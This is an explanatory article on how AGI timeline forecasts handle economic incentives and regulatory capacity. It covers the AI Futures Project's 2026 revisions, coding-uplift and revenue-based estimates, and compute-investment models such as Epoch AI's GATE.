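# How AGI timeline forecasts account for economic incentives and regulatory capacity

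## What AGI forecasts predict and what they assume

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. An AGI timeline forecast is an estimate of when it will arrive, usually given as a probability distribution over dates. The date depends partly on technical questions, such as how far present methods will go, and partly on money and politics. AI that earns more attracts more spending on chips and staff, and governments may or may not have the regulatory capacity (the legal powers, staff, access, technical skill and speed) to slow development. Forecasters account for economic incentives and regulatory capacity very unevenly, and many published dates are based on the assumption that nobody slows development.

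Some forecasters survey AI researchers. Others pool many people's predictions on platforms such as Metaculus, or build models that extend trends in computing power and measured AI ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that forecast dates have moved earlier under all of these methods. The Metaculus median, for instance, went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The review largely assumes that investment and scaling will continue on their present path, and does not work out what would happen if they stopped doing so.

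### Reading a distribution over dates

In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The median, 2034, is the date by which he thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, but his forecast is spread widely around it. He assigns about 3.6 percentage points per year to the seven years from 2028 to 2034 and about 2.3 per year to the eleven years from 2035 to 2045. The last 25% covers everything later, including never. Most AGI forecasts have this lopsided shape, because AGI cannot arrive in the past but can arrive arbitrarily late.

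In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines a similar curve by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher with a reputation for short timelines. The most likely year on that curve was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of AGI arriving by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, ran from 2027 to some year after 2050. Ord worries that listeners take a median of four years to mean "between three and five" and dismiss the forecaster when the named year passes without AGI.

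### Milestones, stages and effective compute

Forecasters rarely mean the same thing by AGI. Alexander means AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, mostly works with narrower milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) covers the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) covers a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Both definitions depend on what a company would give up, which avoids arguments over a list of skills but makes the milestones hard to observe from outside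 the company.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) ranks above these and is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the project's charts, "AGI" means TED-AI, which is a stricter standard than the definition at the start of this section. Transformative AI is instead defined by its effects, as AI whose impact on the economy or society is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Ord forecasts a version of transformative AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years away.

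An AI capability can exist long before it changes society. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then people deploy it in widely used products and workflows. Finally, society changes, meaning that productivity, labour markets or national security measurably shift. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. The gains from AI could come faster, since software spreads over the internet and capable AI might help with its own adoption. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Alexander uses the term "diffusion gap" for the time between AI being able to do a kind of work and AI doing much of it. He accounts for regulation mainly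 in this gap, after the AGI date.

Models of the first stage are usually based on compute, the computing power that companies use to train, test and run AI. More compute makes AI systems more capable, and so do better algorithms, which achieve the same result with less compute. Effective compute combines the two. If a new training method reaches last year's capability with a third of last year's compute, a company that applies it on the same machines triples its effective compute. If the company also doubles the number of machines, the total gain is sixfold. Economic incentives enter these forecasts through revenue and investment, which pay for the machines and for the researchers and experiments that produce better algorithms.

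### Full speed, or allowing for delay

Lifland and colleagues give their dates "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Full-speed forecasts like this estimate when a milestone would arrive if AI progressed as fast as is technically feasible. They don't predict when it will actually arrive.

Take a forecaster who thinks that, at full speed, AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2029. The same forecaster also sees a 40% chance that governments hold development back by two years, starting now. If they do, the chance by the end of 2029 is only what it would have been by the end of 2027, namely 20%. Overall, then, the chance by the end of 2029 is

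0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%.

The median has slipped past 2029, and the forecaster has not changed their mind about the technology at all.

People who run a model often publish an "all-things-considered" forecast next to its raw output. This is their final estimate after adjusting for what the model leaves out, but the adjustments don't necessarily include politics. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project thought his model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%. Both were full-speed forecasts, the only kind the project has chosen to give since that month.

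### The current spread

Digg reported the latest forecast from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, in November 2026 in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. The name "Minimal AGI" suggests a low bar. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a date for full automation, a far higher bar, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published the same month. Ord uses Erdil as an example of someone with long timelines because Erdil's earlier median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. Erdil's forecast has changed since then, so long timelines have been shifting too.

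The newest expert panel comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026, the institute asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

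The last very large survey of AI researchers is older. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, on the assumption that science continues without major disruption. (The same researchers put the full automation of labour at 2116, a gap of 69 years.)

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
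| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the author | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 | Not stated |
| Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | Counts ability only; regulation mostly delays use |
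| Metaculus crowd, early 2026 | AGI by the platform's own, fairly low bar | Median about 2033 | None; real delays count |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Not stated |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Median 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that affordable, commercial AGI exists | Median 2050 (25% by 2039, 75% by 2065) | AGI arrives before 2100, to which they give 80% |

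Some of this spread reflects differences in what was asked rather than disagreement. Metaculus and the expert panel asked about events in the world, so a careful respondent had to allow for bans, pauses and slow approvals. Lifland and colleagues deliberately made no allowance for them. The thresholds for AGI and the survey dates also differ. But definitions do not explain all of the spread. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

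Recent track records favour the earlier dates, at least over short periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. The expert panel also underestimated progress. Its median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, the longest software task an AI could complete with 80% success would be one that takes a human 3.4 hours (this length is called a time horizon). On May 8, before the survey had closed, the AI evaluation organisation METR estimated one model's time horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. An error over eight months suggests that a 2050 median is too late, but it doesn't show by how much.

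### How the AI Futures Project has revised its dates

Ord, drawing on an essay by Helen Toner, recalls that before ChatGPT a long timeline meant no sign of AGI within 30 years, if it came this century at all. Many people with long timelines now say 10 or 20 years. Inside the AI Futures Project, "longer" has meant a shift of a year or two, and the project has both lengthened and shortened its timelines.

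In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that reaches superhuman AI in 2027. They considered that year the most likely, but their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median was 2030 for a coding milestone slightly stronger than the Automated Coder. On December 31, 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new model, and the forecasts shifted later. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was now late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032.

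Three months later the forecast dates moved earlier again, to mid-2028 and mid-2030. AI Futures Project gave several reasons. New models had kept to the fast trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. This second change is a judgement, and it removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new doubling time if growth is purely exponential. The August 2026 update added new methods and moved the dates only slightly earlier.

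A much larger revision followed on November 10. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish, had previously given it a 50% chance before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. April's dates were for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, so comparing the years alone understates how much earlier the new forecasts are.

Lifland and colleagues say the biggest single cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), they estimated that scores on a combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster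 growth in training compute was not the reason, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On that guess, the speed-up from AI alone is about 1.7 times (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

The forecasters then tried several ways of turning this into a date. Simple extrapolations put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027. The full model gives an earlier date partly because, unlike most of the extrapolations, it lets each gain in automation speed up the next. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how much this assumption matters, since a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year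 if the acceleration compounds.

The evidence is fairly thin. It concerns one company, Anthropic, which redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central estimate. Using different data, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that on real work inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend would imply. Both findings can be true, since progress on benchmarks at Anthropic may have sped up while progress on messy work at OpenAI lagged. In that case the forecast depends on which of them better tracks the ability to do AI research, and Anthropic has not released comparable data on its real-world tasks.

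Other readers of the METR report revised their forecasts less. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revision but gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a probability somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nobody slowed down and nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He adds that an outright pause would lengthen all of these timelines, as would pacing, which means deliberately delaying AI above some capability level.

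## Estimating a date from AI's usefulness and revenue

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder from time horizons alone. It extended the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete to estimate the effective compute at which AI would qualify as an Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate this level of compute. One uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The other uses the revenue of the leading AI developer. Each forecaster weights the three methods and combines them into one forecast.

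Time horizons are hard to forecast from because nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. In April, Kokotajlo lowered his guess from three years to one year, and the August update expresses doubt that any finite length is right. Forecasters also disagree about whether the trend will curve upwards as effective compute grows, so their dates differ greatly.

The measurements also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) re-estimated its time horizons in January with a revised set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a time horizon of years to decades at 50% reliability on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, but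 closer to hours or days at 90% reliability. A required time horizon of "one year" therefore means little without a specified set of tasks and success rate.

The August forecast gives uplift the most weight because the authors have a better idea of how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than of its time horizon or revenue. They also expect the gain from AI to grow by a roughly constant factor with each tenfold increase in effective compute, which makes uplift easier to extrapolate than time horizon. However, uplift is harder to measure.

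### The simple uplift model

Engineers who get no help from AI have an uplift of 1, so the model tracks uplift minus one, which is the gain. In the simple version this gain doubles at a constant rate until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder:

months to go = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20x. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Other inputs give other dates:

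| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Doublings | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 8 months | 20x | 4.25 | 34 | June 2029 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 6.57 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.2x | 8 months | 20x | 6.57 | 53 | January 2031 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |

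The last row uses the median requirement from the full AI Futures Model. Kokotajlo prefers 20x because the full model doesn't account for AI's ability to complete coding tasks by less efficient means than a human would use. The choice shifts the date by only about four months, since doubling the required gain adds just one doubling time. A twofold error in the starting gain also shifts the date by one doubling time. The doubling time itself matters more, because it multiplies the number of doublings needed.

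The full model replaces the constant doubling time with an account of how automation spreads through coding work. It combines human engineers and AI agents into a total amount of coding labour at each level of capability. The forecasters enter today's uplift and its doubling time, and the model calculates how capable AI must be before a company would rather have only AI than only humans. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, which the forecasters set so that AI eventually takes over every task. Uplift grows almost exponentially at first, then faster as the Automated Coder gets close. The model also accounts for changes in the growth of effective compute, including those caused by AI speeding up research.

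In August, Kokotajlo's overall median for the Automated Coder at full speed was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070, partly because he allowed for mistakes in the model and a shortage of good training data. Halstead had a more specific worry about extrapolating uplift, which was that AI may gain technical skill faster than sound judgement and alignment with what its users want, according to the AI Futures Project post. Those weaknesses already reduce uplift, so the trend partly reflects them, but they could slow it further once technical skill is no longer the main limit.

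### How much AI speeds up engineers

Kokotajlo's 2x is a compromise between sources that differ by a factor of nearly four. The lowest estimate comes from an experiment in which METR measured an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR (2026) described the data as an unreliable signal. A growing number of developers had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. AI probably helps these developers most, so the estimate is likely too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who signed up, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound.

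The highest estimate, a geometric mean of 4x, comes from an internal survey of Anthropic staff in April 2026. (A geometric mean is less affected by a few very large answers than an ordinary average is.) Kokotajlo also had a private estimate of 1.7x from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which covered all labour in AI research and development. Uplift in coding alone is presumably higher.

The main evidence for the doubling time is again Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain above 1x therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But the later survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend in capability. The forecast corrects for this by treating Mythos as if it had appeared when the trend would have produced it, which gives a doubling time of about 3.5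 months. The two survey figures are also not quite comparable, because the 1.25x is a median among the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, whereas the 4x is a geometric mean.

People who work at an AI company probably overestimate how much its product helps them. If they always report twice the true gain, the starting level is too high but the doubling time is still correct. The doubling time would look too short only if the exaggeration grew over time. Kokotajlo nevertheless chose a doubling time of 5 months rather than 3.5, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the gain was growing more slowly. This choice moved the date in his simple model from November 2027 to May 2028.

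A survey outside the AI Futures Project's main evidence points to slower growth. METR (2026) asked people in the spring how much AI tools increased the value of their work. Respondents put it at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x by March 2027. If we treat these figures as uplift, the gain above 1x doubled about every seven months in the first year, but the forecast for the second year implies a doubling every 20 months. At that rate, an Automated Coder would not arrive until 2033. However, value differs from speed, for which the same people reported a median increase of 3x, and METR expects speed to overstate value. The respondents' forecast for 2027 is also just a guess, and people's guesses about AI have mostly been too low.

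By the autumn, Anthropic staff were reporting much larger gains. According to The Indian Express, those who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the April survey and these informal polls are comparable, the gain grew from 3 to 11 in about half a year, doubling every three to four months. With a starting uplift of 12x and the other inputs unchanged, the simple model puts the Automated Coder four months away.

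That last calculation is too hasty because it compares a self-reported 12x with a threshold that is supposed to be a true 20x. If staff exaggerate now, they will report much more than 20x by the time the Automated Coder exists. The 12x figure is also a poor measure of research speed, since METR estimated that Anthropic's overall progress had roughly doubled. Productive engineers still have to wait for experiments and training runs, so a large gain in labour produces a much smaller gain in progress. For the same reason, Lifland and colleagues emphasised in November that speeding up all progress by 1.7x is a far bigger achievement than making employees 1.7x more productive.

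Raw output is an even worse guide. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports from the prospectus that daily code contributions per engineer between July and September were 45 times their 2024 level. If this were uplift, the Automated Coder would already be here. But much of the extra code may be worth little, and Anthropic was still hiring, with total headcount growing by about 170% in the year to September.

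The autumn evidence also counts against a central assumption of the August model, that each step in capability multiplies the gain by a constant factor. The November analysis implies that this factor has recently been growing. Extending that change in a straight line puts the Superhuman AI Researcher in December 2027, or in July 2027 if AI was hardly speeding up research a year ago. Extending self-reported labour uplift as an exponential gives mid-2028. Greenblatt, to whom Kokotajlo had deferred, was among those surprised. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Uplift has so far been a good choice of variable, but the forecasters underestimated how fast it would grow.

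### From revenue to a date

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd's favourite "benchmark" is revenue, because a company can tune a model to do well on a benchmark more easily than it can make customers pay. He admits that price can differ from value, but thinks price is more likely to be lower. The AI Futures Project was slower to adopt the idea. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) objected that nobody knows what level of revenue would count as AGI, and concluded that forecasters should extrapolate capabilities instead.

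The August model links the two. It measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The authors put the frontier at 161 points in August, rising by 15 points a year. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points, or

revenue = current revenue × 10^(points gained ÷ 15).

The forecasters then guess how much the leading developer would be earning when it had just built an Automated Coder, and use the formula to convert that revenue into an index score. Because revenue depends on capability rather than directly on the date, slower data-centre construction delays revenue growth and faster AI research brings it forward.

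If the index rises 15 points a year, the historical relationship implies that revenue grows tenfold every year, which is about what Anthropic has achieved. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) gives the company's 2025 revenue as $4.59 billion, up 1,089% from the year before. The forecasters did not expect this to last and assumed revenue was growing 5 to 7 times a year. At 6 times a year, a tenfold rise in revenue takes about 19 index points instead of 15.

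Anthropic's latest accounts provide figures for a worked example. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion for July to September, or about $68 billion at an annual rate. Press reports before the filing gave a "run rate", which is a single month's sales multiplied by twelve. Fortune (2026) put this at $47 billion in May. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* later put it at $65 billion, but cautioned that such figures are projections and don't show margins.

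Suppose that an Automated Coder corresponds to annual revenue of $1 trillion, which is what 25 million software engineers would earn at $40,000 each. Revenue must then grow nearly 15-fold. At 6 times a year this takes 18 months, so from the middle of the third quarter the date is February 2028. The threshold is only an illustration, and the result is sensitive to it:

| Revenue at the Automated Coder | Growth of 4.6x a year | Growth of 6x a year | Growth of 10x a year |
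|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | August 2027 | June 2027 | April 2027 |
| $1 trillion | May 2028 | February 2028 | October 2027 |
| $3 trillion | February 2029 | September 2028 | April 2028 |

The 4.6x is the annual pace implied by Anthropic's most recent quarter, when revenue rose 47% from $11.56 billion. The authors were right to expect growth below tenfold, but their estimate may still be too high. But one quarter is weak evidence. Between the first and second quarters, revenue had grown about 2.4 times, an annual pace of more than 35x.

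### What else moves revenue

A developer's revenue can rise without its AI becoming more capable. For example, a company might use 60% of its compute for research and sell the other 40% to customers. If it reversed those proportions, its revenue would rise by half at the same prices. In a forecast that assumes sixfold annual revenue growth, this would look like almost three months of progress towards the Automated Coder. But the change might delay that milestone, since the company would have less compute for research.

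Anthropic's accounts show how much of the revenue growth came from added computing capacity. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that third-quarter revenue was about 12.3 times that of a year earlier, while spending on computing and infrastructure was about 4.8 times as high. Revenue per dollar of that spending therefore rose to about 2.5 times its earlier level. Better models may explain most of that improvement, but so could higher prices, cheaper operation or a larger share of compute going to customers. Anthropic also told investors that customers consistently want more than it has the compute to supply. If so, revenue understates demand and can jump when a new data centre opens.

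A company can also grow its sales faster for a while by accepting thinner margins. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the quarter on short-term computing capacity, which costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts, and its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. Some sales have little to do with useful work in the ordinary sense. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including rival developers who trained their own models on Claude's answers. Leaving out these sales would change the forecast by only about two weeks at sixfold growth.

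Forecasters also have to decide which company's revenue to follow. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to the leaked accounts that Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* discusses. That was nearly three times Anthropic's. In December 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought it perhaps most likely that his company would overtake OpenAI within a year. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue matches its third, its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion, which is 11 times its own 2025 revenue but less than 4 times OpenAI's. If Anthropic is now the leader, the leading company's revenue has therefore grown much more slowly than Anthropic's, because part of Anthropic's growth was catching up with OpenAI. A forecast for the leading developer that continues Anthropic's trend will give too early a date.

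Revenue and uplift can also progress at different rates. On the blog Second Thoughts, a critic observed that by the AI Futures Project's scoring, uplift had reached only 17% of what *AI 2027* predicted, while revenue had reached 80%. The reply was that revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it seems. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, and he became slightly more confident as a result. But he chose the inputs for all three methods, and all three use the same projection of effective compute. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admit they may still have favoured their existing views. Lifland, however, saw the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs. The methods agreed in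 August, but new evidence in November moved the forecast dates much earlier.

### Patel's argument from low revenue

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, used revenue to argue for a later date. In *Thoughts on AI progress*, an essay from December 2025, he pointed out that knowledge workers worldwide earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. If AI could do their jobs, companies would pay trillions for it. AI developers earned a tiny fraction of that, so Patel concluded that the models still lacked essential abilities.

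The usual reply is that revenue is low because businesses adopt every new technology slowly, not because AI lacks capability. Patel thought this was an excuse, because an AI that could work like a human employee would be easier to take on than a human. It could read all of a company's files and messages within minutes. Companies hire people all the time despite the cost and the risk of choosing badly, so they would have even less reason to hesitate over such an AI. This is a good argument against blaming slow adoption for a very large gap between capability and revenue. It is weaker if the gap is only a few years, since software that can do a job may still need permissions, security checks and someone to take responsibility for its mistakes.

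Patel shortened his AI timeline in November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Zvi discusses this change among the reactions to METR's report on Anthropic, but a major reason for it was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

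Hardly anyone pays for theorems, so a forecaster who looked only at revenue would have missed AI's progress in mathematics from modest results to solving famous open problems. AI research could follow a similar course, since a developer that uses its best models internally benefits from them before it sells anything. Low revenue is therefore better evidence about AI's ability to do ordinary paid work than about how close it is to automating research.

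For ordinary work, the gap that Patel described remains. If knowledge workers earn $20 trillion a year, Anthropic's annualized revenue of $68 billion is about one three-hundredth of their pay. Tenfold annual growth would close the gap by early 2029, and sixfold growth by late 2029. Neither pace can last that long unless AI companies find the money and chips to serve so many customers.

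## How expected profits become computing power

AI companies order chips and start building data centres long before the customers arrive. How much they can buy depends less on this year's revenue than on the profits that they and their investors expect, so any forecast based on compute needs an account of future spending. In the older models, the forecaster assumes a spending path. In some newer ones, a simulated investor decides how much to spend.

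### Spending paths set by the forecaster

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to match the human brain, and when somebody could afford a training run that large. Cotra assumed that spending on the largest run would reach about $1 billion in 2025, then double roughly every two years until it leveled off near 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Her median forecast for transformative AI was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in 2022.

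The Direct Approach, a 2023 model from the research institute Epoch AI, has a similar structure. It starts from a largest training run of $61 million in 2023 and lets spending grow by 146% to 246% a year. The cap is somewhere between 0.0137% and 1.46% of world output, and growth slows as spending gets close to it:

spending = cap × (1 − e^(−uncapped spending ÷ cap)).

In the middle of these ranges, uncapped spending nearly triples every year and reaches about $121 billion in 2030. The cap that year is about $190 billion, and the formula gives a training run of about $90 billion. With default settings, the model's median date for transformative AI was 2029, with a 10% chance of arrival by 2025 and a 10% chance of a date after 2084.

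Until October 2023, Epoch AI assumed that spending would grow by only 34% to 91% a year, based on the trend for the very largest training runs. The middle of that range gives a 2030 budget of less than $2 billion. The new range is based on all significant runs, which raises the 2030 budget about fiftyfold.

In both models, spending does not depend on what AI achieves, so neither a product that earned a trillion dollars nor a series of disappointing models would change when chips are bought. Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023) partly fixes this. AI that automates work raises world output, and spending on AI is a share of that output, so success leads to more spending. But Davidson still chose how fast the share grows. It rises slowly until AI can automate a few percent of tasks, then faster, as if investors had taken notice, until it reaches a cap. His median forecast for transformative AI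 was 2043.

### How investment works in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) treats spending as the decision of one imaginary planner, who controls the world economy and divides its output among consumption, AI, research and ordinary capital to maximise the long-run welfare of a typical household. Nobody in the model earns a profit, but the planner invests in AI because AI that can do people's work is worth a great deal, which is much the same reason a company would invest.

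The first step turns money into machines. Let Q be the world's stock of computing power, H the computing power that a dollar buys, and i the value of the hardware that the planner installs each year. Then

change in Q per year = i × H − δ × Q.

Depreciation, δ, is around 30% a year, since chips fail and newer ones make them obsolete. The planner also has to pay more than i, because chip factories take years to build and rapid expansion strains the supply chain. The full bill is

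I = Q ÷ (χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × i × H ÷ Q)^χ − 1],

where a sets how soon these adjustment costs start to matter and χ sets how steeply they rise. Take a as one year and χ as 3, purely for illustration. Hardware then costs 1.1 times its list price if the planner adds 10% to the stock in a year, 2.3 times if the planner adds 100%, and 4.3 times at 200%. Without adjustment costs, the planner would buy far more hardware at the very start.

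The planner can also pay for research, which raises H and software efficiency, S. Effective compute is Q × S, so better software gets more out of every chip already in use, while better hardware only helps with new purchases.

Compute then automates tasks. Suppose that AI can do every task in the economy after a training run of T units of effective compute, and that automation first starts to rise with a run 10^Δ times smaller. Between these two points, a run of size M allows AI to do a share of tasks equal to

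f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × [1 − log₁₀(T ÷ M) ÷ Δ],

where f₀ is the share at the start. If Δ is 5, each tenfold increase in M automates another fifth of the tasks that only people could do at the start. M includes an allowance for letting AI work on a problem for longer, which can partly make up for a smaller training run.

The next step is from automation to output. The planner runs copies of the AI as "digital workers" on the tasks it can do, and moves people to the rest. Output is

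Y = A × W^(1 − α − μ) × K^α × F^μ.

K is ordinary capital, F is land and natural resources, and the exponents set how much each input matters. A is all other technology, which the model holds constant. W combines the work of people and AI:

W = [average over all tasks of (people + digital workers)^ρ]^(1 ÷ ρ).

Because ρ is negative, the tasks with the fewest workers limit W the most. With the default value of −0.65, unlimited digital workers on 30% of tasks make W only about 2.5 times as large, even after all human workers have moved to the other 70%. W becomes 5.8 times as large with unlimited digital workers on half of all tasks, and about 345 times as large with them on 90%. Most of the gain comes as the last tasks are automated, so the planner has a reason to spend heavily while AI still earns little.

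Higher output then pays for the next round of investment:

Y = consumption + I + hardware research + software research + investment in ordinary capital.

By default, the planner knows in advance how much compute each level of automation needs. An optional setting removes this foresight, so the planner considers several automation curves that are identical at first but level off at different heights. If one curve stops at 30% of tasks and another continues to 100%, the planner cannot tell which is right before automation reaches 30%. It invests more cautiously in the meantime, which delays automation.

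### Why the model wants $25 trillion

In GATE, a model Epoch AI released in March 2025, investment in compute can exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the actual level at the time of release. Even with modest returns to research, the simulated world gathers enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. The model assumes that any task can be automated with enough compute. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the optimal AI investment for 2025 alone at $25 trillion, compared with real commitments of about $500 billion, such as OpenAI's plan to spend that sum on its Stargate project over four years.

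The planner wants to spend so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could do most of their work, having it even one year sooner would be worth tens of trillions of dollars.

Moderate doubt about AGI explains only a small part of the gap. Potlogea and Ho gave the planner a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks, and also made research spending look only a tenth as effective. Together these changes cut the initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, though the research change had almost no effect by itself. Real investors must therefore be much more sceptical, or face obstacles that the model leaves out. Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors may expect regulation to block the use of AI, or governments to tax away unusually high returns. They see the gap as at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they can't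 tell which explanation matters most.

The model leaves out the difficulty of financing. Its planner can cut the world's consumption and put a quarter of all output into AI, whereas a company has to persuade lenders and shareholders. The company can't offer them the whole $50 trillion, because competition may pass most of the gains on to customers. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, notes that if markets were complete enough, they would make the same choices as a planner, except where research has spillovers. He wanted the model to include taxes, subsidies and other "wedges" between what investors earn and what society gains. Some of these would raise investment. For instance, companies may overinvest early to secure a monopoly if the winner takes nearly the whole market.

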